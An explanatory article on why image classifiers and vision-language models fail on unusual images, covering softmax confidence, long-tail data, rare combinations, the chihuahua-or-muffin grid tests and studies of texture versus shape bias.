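# Rare and out-of-distribution images that defeat image classifiers

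## What makes an image unusual to a classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a score for each label in a fixed list, such as "dog", "sofa" and "king penguin". Photo libraries use classifiers to make pictures searchable, and online platforms use them to check uploads. Engineers train a classifier by adjusting its internal numbers until its scores fit the labels on a large set of pictures, so how it scores a new image depends heavily on which pictures they used. Classifiers do well on typical photographs but can fail on unusual ones, often giving the wrong label a high probability. For example, a classifier may label a sofa with a leopard-print cover as a big cat.

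### From pixels to a probability

A classifier with only three labels (dog, cat and sofa) might be given a photograph of a dog on a lawn. It first shrinks the picture to a standard size, commonly 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the picture becomes a list of 150,528 numbers. A neural network passes this list through many layers of arithmetic. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to textures, shapes and parts such as ears. Training produces whatever features help to predict the labels, without engineers choosing them.

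By the last layer the photograph has become a list of feature values, $h$. From it the classifier computes one raw score for each label $k$, the logit:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

Training sets the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b_k$. A feature that often appeared with dogs in the training pictures gets a positive weight for "dog", and the sum is the same whether that feature comes from the dog or from the lawn.

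The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the logits for dog, cat and sofa are 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by the total gives about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The largest of these probabilities, 0.84, is the classifier's confidence.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of −6, −8 and −9 for dog, cat and sofa give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 6, 4 and 3, with "dog" at 0.84, even though every raw score is much lower. The probabilities must also add up to one across the listed labels, and the list has no "none of these" option, so even for a photograph of a teapot the classifier divides all the probability among dog, cat and sofa. A confidence of 0.84 measures how far "dog" scores above the other labels and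 does not directly measure how closely the picture resembles anything in the training set.

### The training distribution and its long tail

The training distribution is the mix of images that the training examples came from, including how often each kind appears. The test distribution is the mix of images that the classifier processes afterwards, in use or in evaluation. An out-of-distribution image is of a kind that is rare or absent in the training distribution.

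Researchers commonly train a classifier on one part of an image collection and test it on the rest. Rare kinds of image are then as rare in the test as in training, so they barely affect the average score. Suppose 1% of the test images are of rare kinds, and the classifier gets 95% of the others right. It scores about 94% if it gets every rare image wrong and about 95% if it gets them all right.

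The one percent figure is invented, and the real share may be much larger because images can be rare in so many ways. Situations that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of what occurs are called the long tail. Feldman (2019) models this mathematically in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* by treating each class as a mixture of subpopulations. "Bird", for instance, covers many species, in close-up, in foliage and against the sky. A learning algorithm may do badly on a subpopulation until its training set includes at least one example of it.

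Feldman considers a case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training samples, where the frequency of the $i$-th most common subpopulation is proportional to $1/i$ (a Zipf distribution). About 17% of the training samples are then the only one from their subpopulation. The chance that the next image comes from a subpopulation with no training examples is also about 17%, because in a random sample, the fraction of examples that are the only one from their subpopulation is close to the total probability of the subpopulations the sample missed.

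That 17% is not an error rate, because the learner in Feldman's basic model cannot work out many of the labels from other examples, whereas a real classifier can apply much of what it learns about one sort of bird to another. Experiments do give the general picture some support. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) estimated how much individual training examples change accuracy on individual test examples, and found that memorising single examples brought significant benefits on several standard benchmarks. Whether a classifier gets an atypical picture right can therefore depend heavily on whether one particular similar picture was in the training set.

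Feldman adds that subpopulations depend on the features the algorithm uses, so they need not match categories a person would recognise. A picture that looks ordinary to a person can therefore belong to a subpopulation that is rare for the classifier.

### Four kinds of difficult image

People often run together four situations under the heading of pictures that confuse a classifier:

- Look-alikes of two known classes. Norwich terriers and Norfolk terriers look very much alike, and a photograph can be perfectly typical of its breed and still be hard to place. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, avoided such pairs when they collected difficult photographs, because mixing up two terriers shows less about a classifier's faults than mistaking a Persian cat for a candle.
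- Known objects with an unusual feature or in an unusual setting. The American alligator is a class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use for training and testing. For pictures of one swimming, Hendrycks and colleagues report the labels "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". A dog with five legs also belongs here.
- Objects of no known class. The standard ImageNet list of 1,000 labels includes triceratops but not T-Rex. For a picture of a T-Rex, every available answer is wrong.
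- Images that someone altered on purpose to cause an error. *Deep Nets* (2018), a critical review of neural networks in vision, reproduces a photograph that a network correctly labelled as a king penguin. After researchers added faint, specially computed noise, the network's label was "chihuahua". Such a change is an adversarial perturbation.

A good system would abstain or ask a person when shown the T-Rex, but abstaining is only second best for the alligator, because a correct label exists.

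Much of the technical literature instead distinguishes two kinds of shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) separates semantic shift, where new categories appear (a bicycle, for a system with no bicycle category), from covariate shift, where the categories stay the same but other features change (familiar objects at night). The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), which relates unfamiliar data to adversarial examples, starts from the same distinction. Look-alikes fit neither kind, since two typical terriers that resemble each other involve no shift.

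*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) counts adversarial examples as covariate shift, along with changes of style. That is reasonable with respect to the label, since the noisy penguin is still a penguin. However, it groups the penguin with the swimming alligator, and the two images have quite different origins. Alligators swim whether or not classifiers exist, while someone computed the penguin's noise to make a network fail. How often such images turn up therefore depends on what attackers want. An edited picture is adversarial only if its maker searched for changes that produce the wrong label, so a collage made without that search is just an unusual scene.

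The forum post *Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors* argues that illusions work because the human visual system relies on assumptions that normally hold. A commenter objects that adversarial pictures can produce seemingly arbitrary wrong labels, whereas illusions produce a small set of easily interpreted errors. The objection seems right for computed noise but weaker for unusual scenes, where the error often follows from which things usually appear together.

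The category "no known class" depends on a fixed list of classes, but vision-language models, which take both images and text, make the list easier to change. Some of these models match images to text. OpenAI's CLIP, for example, converts an image and a set of candidate captions into lists of numbers and selects the caption whose numbers are closest to the image's. A user can add "a photo of a T-Rex" to the candidates without any new training. Other models take an image and a question and write an answer, as chat assistants that accept photographs do. A T-Rex can then have a correct answer and still be rare in the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), a survey that revisits the older classification for these models, still starts from covariate and semantic shift.

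### Common parts, rare combination

An image can be unusual because it combines familiar things in a rare way, and a longer list of words does not help much with that. Apples and melted things are both common in photographs, but melted apples are not. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) counted noun-adjective pairs in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. Most of the possible pairs never appeared, and plausible ones such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or absent.

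*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) uses a measure that separates the rarity of a pair from the rarity of its parts, the pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose "apple" occurs in one caption in 1,000 and "melted" in one in 10,000. If the words were independent, they would appear together in one caption in 10 million, or 40 times in 400 million captions. If they appear together only four times, the ratio of actual to expected occurrences is 0.1, and the PMI, which is the logarithm of that ratio, is negative. Checking each word's frequency separately would not show that the combination is rare. Any test of unfamiliarity that checks objects and surroundings separately can miss unusual combinations in the same way. A new batch of pictures could contain the usual numbers of apples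 and melted things but far more melted apples than usual.

The number of possible combinations grows very fast with the number of concepts combined. The concept list in that study has 21,718 words, which gives about 236 million possible pairs and 1.7 trillion possible triples. *Deep Nets* gives the example of a single computer-generated object with 13 parameters, such as camera position, lighting and texture. If each parameter can take 1,000 values, there are $10^{39}$ possible images of that object.

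A classifier does not need an example of every possible image, since most differ trivially, but it does need to handle familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations. An example in *Deep Nets* suggests that networks can fail badly at this. Researchers pasted a guitar into a picture of a monkey in the jungle, and the network labelled the monkey as a human and the guitar as a bird. The review's explanation is that humans carry guitars more often than monkeys do, and that a bird is more likely than a guitar to appear near a monkey in a jungle. Both labels would be sensible guesses for someone who could not see the picture well.

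In one controlled experiment, Uselis and colleagues took two attributes, such as digit and colour, with three values each, and trained a network on six of the nine possible combinations. Accuracy was near 100% on those six. On the other three, accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell by around 78%, although the training images included every digit and every colour. In another dataset, accuracy at recognising the hue of objects fell by only 17% on unseen combinations.

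Accuracy on unseen combinations still dropped by 60 to 80% when the network was trained on four times as many images of the same combinations. This is weak evidence about the value of more data, because each value of one attribute occurred with only one value of the other in that experiment, so no number of such images could have separated the two. The finding that more variety helped is more informative. Once the training set covered more than 75% of the combinations, accuracy on the rest passed 90% on most of the datasets.

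The reason seems to lie in how the network arranges its features. Write $u_{\text{red}}$ for the list of numbers that stands for "red" and $u_7$ for the one that stands for "seven". With enough variety in training, the features of a red seven come close to a plain sum:

$$u_{\text{red},\,7} = u_{\text{red}} + u_7$$

A new colour then changes one term and leaves the other unchanged, so the digit stays readable. Uselis and colleagues prove that if this structure holds exactly, and the individual vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others correctly. Existing large models have only part of this structure. CLIP and DINO (a family of networks that learn from images without labels) did better than chance on new combinations and exceeded 90% on some attributes, but none reached the theorem's perfect accuracy.

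Most of these test images are simple and computer-generated, so the size of the drops does not carry over to photographs. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP on real scenes with combinations of objects that were new relative to its training data, and found that CLIP does better when the individual objects are more common in that data. But the study counted only tangible objects and left out actions and style, so it offers little evidence about an apple in a strange state.

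### Rare pictures and black swans

Some writers call any rare failure a "black swan", but *Prologue to The Black Swan* (Taleb, 2007) uses the phrase more narrowly, for an event that nothing in the past convincingly pointed to, that has an extreme impact, and that people afterwards explain in ways that make it look predictable. The name comes from the European belief that all swans were white, which lasted until Europeans encountered black ones in Australia. For a classifier whose training images of swans were all white, a black swan would be a known object with an unusual feature, and would not meet Taleb's definition.

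Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, offer a formal definition for environments that do not change over time. It applies to a state-action pair $(s,a)$, meaning a situation together with what someone does in it. Let $R$ be the true reward of the pair, negative for a loss, and $P$ its true probability. A function $u^-$ gives the loss as people perceive it. The pair is a black swan if it meets two conditions:

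1. $R - u^-(R) < -C$ for a large constant $C$, so that the true loss is far worse than the perceived one.
2. $0 < P < \epsilon$ for a small constant $\epsilon$, while the perceived probability is zero.

For the second condition, Lee and colleagues list all pairs from least to most probable and apply a distortion function $w^-$ to the running total of their probabilities. A pair counts as "perceived as impossible" if adding it leaves the distorted total unchanged. The world has not changed, so the surprise comes from human misperception.

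Most misclassified images are not black swans, because they neither have an extreme impact nor show something people thought impossible. A loss arises only when a person or machine acts on the label, and a wrong tag in a photo album does almost no harm. No one thinks it impossible for an alligator to swim, either. *Deep Nets* mentions rare errors that would be disastrous, such as a car running over a baby or a program missing a tumour. Engineers already worry about both, so these errors are black swans only where the people in charge had put their probability at zero.

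## Can a machine tell a chihuahua from a muffin?

The best-known pictures of look-alike classes began as a joke. In March 2016 Karen Zack, posting on Twitter as @teenybiscuit, shared grids that mixed photographs of an animal with photographs of something that resembles it, usually food. Willamette Week, a Portland newspaper, reproduced "labradoodle or fried chicken" from 3 March, "sheepdog or mop" from 9 March and "chihuahua or muffin" from 10 March. NPR's *Canine Or Cuisine?* (2016) adds "puppy or bagel" and reports Zack's view that the labradoodle grid started the trend.

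The chihuahua grid has 16 tiles, half of them dogs and half muffins. Helm and Gurevych (2026) point out in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* that a chihuahua's snout and eyes look very much like blueberries from a distance. Both kinds of tile show a round tan shape with about three dark spots, which are either two eyes and a nose or berries. The close crop also leaves out most other clues, such as legs or a plate.

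### Six services and sixteen tiles

In September 2017, Mariya Yao tested six commercial image recognition services on the grid for TOPBOTS, a website about AI. She cut the grid into its 16 tiles and sent each one to Amazon Rekognition, Microsoft Computer Vision, Google Cloud Vision, IBM Watson Visual Recognition, Clarifai and Cloudsight. Cloudsight combines software with human workers and returns a single caption, so its results are poor evidence of what software can do alone. The others return a list of labels with scores, and Microsoft also adds a caption.

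The services had little trouble with the dogs. TOPBOTS's *chihuahua vs muffin* (2017) lists the raw results in full, and no service gave any of the eight dog tiles a food label. Amazon named the breed on all eight, and Google and IBM on six each. Microsoft and Clarifai recognised every dog but never named the breed.

All the serious errors were on muffins. Microsoft's captions described two muffins as stuffed animals, one as a teddy bear and one as "a close up of an animal", with scores from 0.55 to 0.81. For a tile that Cloudsight rejected as blurry, Google returned only "snout" (0.62) and "dog breed group" (0.58). Clarifai made the most confident error, labeling one muffin "dog" with a score of 0.99. It also labeled that muffin "sweet" (0.95) and "pastry" (0.79). These scores add up to well over one, so they are not softmax probabilities. Clarifai evidently scored each label separately,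 so a muffin could count as both a dog and a pastry, and Clarifai's 0.99 may not be on the same scale as Google's 0.62.

Yao warns that a real comparison of the services would need a defined purpose, a suitable test set and a measure of success. She reports that only Google ever returned "muffin" as its first label, but Amazon gave "muffin" the joint highest score on six of the eight muffins. Amazon prints tied labels in alphabetical order, so "bread", "dessert" and "food" came before "muffin". Amazon therefore gets none of the muffins right if only the first printed label counts, six if a tie for the top score counts, and all eight if any food label counts.

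Eight muffins is also a small sample. Google put "muffin" first for seven of them in the raw results (Yao's article gives six out of seven). Zack picked the pictures for their resemblance to dogs, but even for a random sample of such pictures, seven out of eight would give an exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate of about 47% to over 99%.

### Why more examples can settle it

The logits from the previous section show what makes this pair hard. A classifier prefers "muffin" to "chihuahua" when this difference is positive:

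$$z_{\text{muffin}} - z_{\text{chihuahua}} = (w_{\text{muffin}} - w_{\text{chihuahua}}) \cdot h + (b_{\text{muffin}} - b_{\text{chihuahua}})$$

A feature with the same weight for both labels doesn't affect the choice between them. Dark spots and a tan colour are typical of both chihuahuas and muffins, so they do little to separate the two, and the pictures lie close together in feature space. The classifier has to rely on other features, such as fur, the edge of an ear or the texture of crumbs.

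Suppose that in a picture of a dog, the spots add 3 to both logits and the fur adds 0.5 to "chihuahua" only. Between the two labels, "chihuahua" gets a probability of about 0.62. If further training raises the contribution of fur to 3, the probability rises to 0.95, even though the spots still add 3 to both logits. Training can do this because photographs of both classes are easy to find, and each one that can't be classified by its spots pushes the network towards features that distinguish the two. This fails only when the picture is too small or blurred to show any distinguishing feature.

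Togootogtokh and Amartuvshin (2018), in *Deep Learning Approach for Very Similar Objects Recognition*, trained a network only to tell chihuahuas from muffins. They took VGG19, an image network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on 500 images of chihuahuas and 500 of muffins. They report an accuracy close to 98%.

That is about what one would expect, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Togootogtokh and Amartuvshin collected 1,000 images and describe training on all of them, so it is unclear where the test images came from. Their pseudocode, read literally, also puts flipped copies of test images into the training set, which would inflate the score, though this may just be careless notation. Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment properly could now use a larger public collection of 6,000 chihuahua and muffin pictures from Google Images, described in *Two Is Better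 Than One* (2024), a paper on detecting anomalies.

Adding more examples of the two classes helps much less with a feature that is rare in the training data. Yao reports on TOPBOTS that she also tried cupcakes decorated to look like dogs. Google scored "dog like mammal" at 0.89 and "cake" at 0.79, while Clarifai gave "food" 0.99 and "mammal" 0.96. Another thousand ordinary chihuahuas and a thousand plain muffins would probably not fix this, and might make it worse by strengthening the link between a dog's face and the label "dog". The network would need to train on cakes with faces, which are rare in ordinary photographs. A sofa with a leopard-print cover poses the same problem, with texture as the misleading cue, so a classifier could sort Zack's grid perfectly and still fail on the sofa.

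### Recognising the tiles or remembering the grid

A famous picture is also a flawed test because the training data may contain it along with the answer. This is especially likely for models trained on large amounts of web material, because people have widely shared and discussed the chihuahua grid.

In late 2023 users found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model that could by then take images, sorted the original grid correctly. Quantum Bit, a Chinese technology outlet, reports that when Xin Eric Wang of the University of California, Santa Cruz, shuffled the same tiles, GPT-4 miscounted the pictures and mislabelled chihuahuas that it had labelled correctly before. Wang guessed that GPT-4 had memorised the answer from its training data. When other users tried a simpler three-by-three grid, GPT-4 still made many errors, but it labelled five out of five tiles correctly when they were sent one at a time.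 One user got the right answer by adding both "take a deep breath" and "think step by step" to the request, but GPT-4's reply mentioned a famous meme, so memorisation may have helped there too.

Shuffling the tiles is a good way to separate recognition from memory because it changes only their arrangement. However, these were single replies, and a model's replies can vary between attempts. A more reliable test would repeat the question many times for the original image and for many different shuffles, then compare the success rates. The five correct answers on single tiles also suggest that much of the difficulty came from having many pictures in one image.

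*Muffin or Chihuahua?* (Fan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of questions about images with several panels. The researchers credit discussion of a Twitter post about the meme with helping to shape the study, but their test pictures come from other collections. For the computer-generated part of the benchmark, they kept only pictures that the models could interpret correctly when shown alone, then placed two to eight of them on one canvas. GPT-4o, OpenAI's best model in the test, averaged 75.5% on these canvases, compared with 96% for people.

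They then looked for the cause, using questions about a single panel. When they removed the other panels and left the target at its original size, all eight models improved. When they enlarged the target to fill the whole image, the models answered every question correctly. For most models the second gain was smaller than the first, so the neighbouring panels had hurt accuracy more than the loss of detail. Resemblance between panels, as in a grid of near-identical dogs and muffins, also lowered accuracy for five of the eight models. Gemini Pro Vision, for example, rose from 74.2% to 81.3% when the panels looked less alike.

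Helm and Gurevych rearranged Zack's tiles on a much larger scale. They took the pictures from TOPBOTS and filled new grids of up to 256 cells with them. In one task the model had to decide whether a numbered cell held a muffin or a chihuahua. In the other it had to find the only muffin among chihuahuas. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, a fairly small open model, without any extra training:

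| Grid | Muffin or chihuahua in one cell (chance: 50%) | Finding the only muffin | Chance of guessing its cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 89.5% | – | – |
| 2 × 2 | 86.5% | 90.3% | 25% |
| 4 × 4 | 83.5% | 76.0% | 6.3% |
| 8 × 8 | 69.3% | 56.8% | 1.6% |
| 16 × 16 | 57.8% | 1.8% | 0.4% |

The model scored 83.5% on new arrangements in grids of the original size. This must mostly reflect recognition, even if the training data included the individual tiles, because a memorised answer to the original grid would not help with a new arrangement. The model also got about one in ten wrong when a single tile filled the whole image, where neither crowding nor layout could have caused the errors.

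On the largest grids, the main problem seems to be seeing the right cell clearly. Helm and Gurevych trained a version of the model to enlarge part of the image before it answers. On 16 × 16 grids, that version reached 78.3% on the first task with the zoom tool and 58.8% without it. They designed the experiment to study zooming, not memory, so it doesn't show how much memorisation helped GPT-4 in 2023. Models with far more than seven billion parameters may do considerably better.

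### Two possible answers or a thousand

"Chihuahua or muffin?" offers only two answers. Naming an object without such help is harder, and Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, measured how much harder. They tested five models that take images and answer in text, using photographs from ImageNet. On a sample of 625 pictures, judged by the original labels, GPT-4o scored:

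- 99.6% when it chose among four names and the three wrong ones were random;
- 90.7% when the wrong names were ones that a conventional classifier tends to confuse with the right one;
- 74.7% when it had to choose from all 1,000 names.

The pictures and the model stayed the same, and only the list of answers changed. Zack's question is like the second format, but with one well-chosen wrong answer instead of three. A model could therefore do well on it and still make many errors when choosing from a full list.

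Kisel and colleagues also let the models answer freely and matched each answer to the nearest ImageNet name. On 31,250 pictures, GPT-4o scored lower this way than with the full list (70.9% against 76.4%), while Qwen3-VL, a leading open model, scored slightly higher (68.7% against 66.7%). GPT-4o's lead was therefore about 10 points with the list and 2 without it. Scores also depend on how answers outside the list are handled. LLaVA-OneVision, another open model, gave such answers for 26.8% of the pictures. It scored 43.4% when these counted as wrong and 52.7% when the nearest listed name replaced them.

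Errors in the reference labels also distort the scores. Yao had already found an ImageNet "muffin" that most people would call a cupcake. ImageNet gives each picture one label, but when Kisel and colleagues had people relabel those 31,250 pictures, 37.9% showed objects from more than one class and 4.3% showed nothing from ImageNet's list of classes. About 9.6% had valid labels that did not include the original, and some of these pictures also showed more than one class.

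With the new labels, GPT-4o's score rose from 76.4% to 82.4% and Qwen3-VL's from 68.7% to 76.7%. EVA-02, a conventional classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at 90%, so its lead over GPT-4o shrank from almost 14 points to under 8. The new scoring is more lenient, because it accepts any valid label and counts every answer as correct when no label fits. But the leniency did not raise EVA-02's score. According to Kisel and colleagues, this is because models that depend more on the training labels benefit less from correcting them. On single-label pictures where the new label contradicts the old one, GPT-4o scored 38.3% and EVA-02 26.8%.

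The new labels are imperfect too. In a second round, annotators reviewed the pictures whose original label had been dropped and saw GPT-4o's answer among several anonymous suggestions. When that answer was valid but disagreed with the new labels, they adopted it or added it about half the time. So some of GPT-4o's remaining errors were probably labeling errors, though a plausible suggestion may also have swayed the annotators. The only closed model tested was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so these scores probably understate what the best models of 2026 can do.

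Better labels do not remove every difficulty. Kisel and colleagues report that one picture, of an espresso in a goblet instead of a cup, confused both models and people.

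## Why does a familiar texture or setting outweigh the object itself?

The leopard-print sofa became a well-known example through the blog post *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…* (Khurshudov, 2015). Khurshudov was impressed that a network could tell leopards, jaguars and cheetahs apart, which he couldn't do himself. The three cats differ in build and coat. A jaguar has large rosettes with a spot inside, a leopard has smaller rosettes, and a cheetah has plain spots. Khurshudov suspected that the network used the coat and little else, so he gave it a picture of a sofa with a leopard-print cover.

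CaffeNet, a freely available network trained on ImageNet, returned "class 290", which is the jaguar if ImageNet's labels start from zero. Khurshudov also tried services from Clarifai, Wolfram, Microsoft and Google, and reports that none recognized the sofa after he rotated the picture 90 degrees. Rotation adds an unusual position to an unusual cover, so the errors on the rotated picture can't all be attributed to the spots.

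Khurshudov's explanation is more useful than the single sofa example, which proves little. If a training set has 99 leopards and one sofa, a classifier that always answers "leopard" is wrong only 1% of the time. These numbers don't fit ImageNet, which has a class for sofas ("studio couch") and an average of about 1,280 training pictures per class. But ImageNet lacks spotted sofas, and the argument also works for those.

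### The odds on a spotted sofa

Bayes' rule gives the odds between two classes once a cue is known:

$$\frac{P(\text{leopard} \mid \text{spots})}{P(\text{sofa} \mid \text{spots})} = \frac{P(\text{spots} \mid \text{leopard})}{P(\text{spots} \mid \text{sofa})} \times \frac{P(\text{leopard})}{P(\text{sofa})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that spots are visible in 95% of leopard pictures and 0.1% of sofa pictures, and that both classes are equally common. The spots alone then favour "leopard" by 950 to 1 (0.95/0.001), or a probability of 99.9%. In logits, that is a lead of about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 950. If spots and shape are independent within each class, their ratios multiply, so the rest of the evidence, mainly the shape, has to favour "sofa" by more than 950 to 1 for the classifier to choose it. If the classifier gets only 100 to 1 from the shape, it still chooses "leopard"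 by 9.5 to 1, with a confidence of about 90%.

People easily overcome the 950 to 1 odds, because leopards don't have armrests and seat cushions. So Bayes' rule doesn't force the mistake, and a classifier that weighed the whole picture correctly would answer "sofa". But training gives a classifier very little reason to learn to do this.

With 1,000 pictures of each class and the same invented percentages, the rule "leopard if there are spots, otherwise sofa" misclassifies 51 of the 2,000 pictures: 50 leopards with no visible spots and one spotted sofa. Training will favour shape features that identify the 50 leopards, but those features don't have to outweigh spots, because none are visible in those pictures. The spotted sofa is the only picture that favours a shape feature strong enough to outweigh spots, and classifying it correctly raises accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. The network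 might also just memorise that picture, which would not help it classify a spotted sofa of another design.

Khurshudov adds a reason specific to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the whole image. A leopard's outline changes when it curls up or turns its back, but its coat looks much the same from every side, so counting spots from anywhere in the image is a simple rule that works for every pose. This rule may also make the network overconfident. If one patch of a sofa cover has spots, the next almost certainly does too and adds little new evidence, but a network that sums the contributions of all the patches can count the same evidence many times.

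A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't define the object. More training pictures can weaken a particular shortcut. If 10% of the sofas in the example had spots, the spots would favour "leopard" by only 9.5 to 1, and the shape, which favours "sofa" by 100 to 1, would outweigh them. Khurshudov agrees that adding sofas would help, but thinks there will always be another anomaly, since people can put any pattern on any object.

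### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested how people and networks classify pictures whose texture and shape conflict. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine photographs of 160 objects with 48 textures. This gave 1,280 pictures in 16 categories. One picture had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Four convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures.

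The usual score for this test is the shape bias. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

and answers that match neither are left out. People scored 95.9%. The networks scored between 17.2% (VGG-16) and 42.9% (AlexNet), with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a network that many later studies use for comparison. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" 63.9% and "indri", a kind of lemur, 26.4%. No cat was among its top three labels.

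Geirhos and colleagues also provide some evidence that networks can do fairly well on ordinary photographs while ignoring shape. They tested BagNets, networks that can only use small patches of the image and cannot learn how distant parts fit together. A BagNet with patches of 9 × 9 pixels included the correct ImageNet label in its top five answers for 70.0% of pictures, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. They also repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When trained and tested on the repainted pictures, the BagNet scored only 10.0%, and ResNet-50 scored 79.0%.

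ResNet-50 can therefore learn to use shape when texture is no help. Training on the repainted pictures raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. Its accuracy on normal photographs, counting only its top answer, fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, so texture was useful evidence that the network now used less. Training on repainted and normal pictures together, then on normal ones alone, raised accuracy to 76.7%.

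### Is it really texture?

Unlike the spots on a spotted sofa, the texture in these test pictures also covers the background. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that this favours texture, because convolutional networks add up evidence from the whole picture. They also point out that the "texture" often includes colours and bits of outline, and that the icons on the response screen showed silhouettes, which may have nudged people towards shape.

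The background seems to matter. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) compares the original pictures with versions that have texture only inside the object. Removing the background texture raised the shape-bias scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures did. A network's shape bias can therefore change a lot when only the test pictures change.

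Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Smoothing away fine surface detail left a basic ResNet-50 with 80% of its original accuracy. Cutting the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, which destroys the overall shape, left 83%. A 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels, left 28%, compared with 62% for a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe and 76% for people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mostly on local shape, and that better training reduces the dependence.

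The 80% is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers measured a nearly identical setting of the smoothing filter and found that it left about half of the texture in place. They also chose most of the pictures from those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, so the pictures probably contained plenty of other cues that a classifier could use.

The two experiments also measure different things. Burgert and colleagues measure what happens when a cue is weak, while Geirhos and colleagues measure which cue a classifier follows when cues conflict. A classifier might recognise a plain grey leopard by its ears and legs and still label a spotted sofa as a leopard, because the sofa's shape and texture suggest different labels. The older test, by Geirhos and colleagues, is therefore closer to the sofa case, even though its exact percentages are unreliable.

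Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found a further reason to distrust the percentages. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match either the shape or the texture, so a network that gets the shape right on 8% of pictures and the texture on 2% has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that gets 80% and 20%. With all of ImageNet's labels available, convolutional networks on average matched the shape on 4% of the pictures and the texture on 21%, so most answers matched neither. When only the test's own classes counted, they matched 20% and 30%. Their shape bias is therefore 16% or 40%, depending only on the list of allowed labels. People also agreed poorly on which textures the pictures contained, so some of their preference for shape may mean that they couldn't make out the texture.

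Kim and colleagues propose separate pictures for shape and texture, and measure how high the right label ranks among all the labels:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the rank of the correct label for picture $i$, so a correct label ranked first scores 1 and one ranked fourth scores 0.25. ResNet-50 showed almost no preference on these pictures. Texture made up 0.49 of its combined sensitivity, compared with 0.77 on the older test. But the new pictures don't set the two cues against each other, so the result shows that ResNet-50 can use either cue alone, but not which one it would rely on for the sofa.

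### Textures in ordinary photographs

Style transfer produces artificial pictures. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, looked for the same effect in real photographs. They started with 362,880 computer-generated pictures of textures, in 56 kinds such as "grid" and "fluffy", and recorded which ImageNet labels ResNet-50 gave them. Many of the pairings made sense, such as waffled textures labelled "waffle iron". ResNet-50 gave more than 25,000 of the pictures, about 7%, an object label with over 96% confidence, although they were meant to show only a surface.

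Hoak and colleagues identified the texture in a photograph by comparing ResNet-50's probabilities for the photograph with the labels the network typically gives each kind of texture, and choosing the closest match. They applied this method to ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues collected because a classifier got them wrong. In over 90% of these photographs, the texture was not the one most common for the true label. In up to 60%, the texture matched the network's wrong label and not the true label.

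Hoak and colleagues conclude that texture explains these errors, but their method is partly circular because it infers the texture from the network's own answer. If ResNet-50 labels a photograph "honeycomb", the method will tend to assign whatever texture the network associates with honeycombs, even if the photograph has no such pattern. A wrong label would then almost automatically come with a "wrong" texture. They checked the method against people, who chose the method's texture from four options 61% of the time, well above the 25% expected by chance. But they ran this check on ordinary ImageNet pictures, which the network usually labels correctly.

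A stronger test would have people name the textures without knowing the network's answers, or would change only the texture. The confident labels for pure textures don't have the circularity problem, and they show that texture alone can be enough for a confident answer, but not how often it outweighs a clearly visible object.

### Newer models on the same pictures

Vision-language models choose shape more often than the older classifiers did. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave many such models the pictures from Geirhos and colleagues and asked them to pick one of the 16 categories. The models' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. A version of CLIP that many of them use to process images scored about 60%, so much of the shift toward shape was already present before the language part of the model received the image data.

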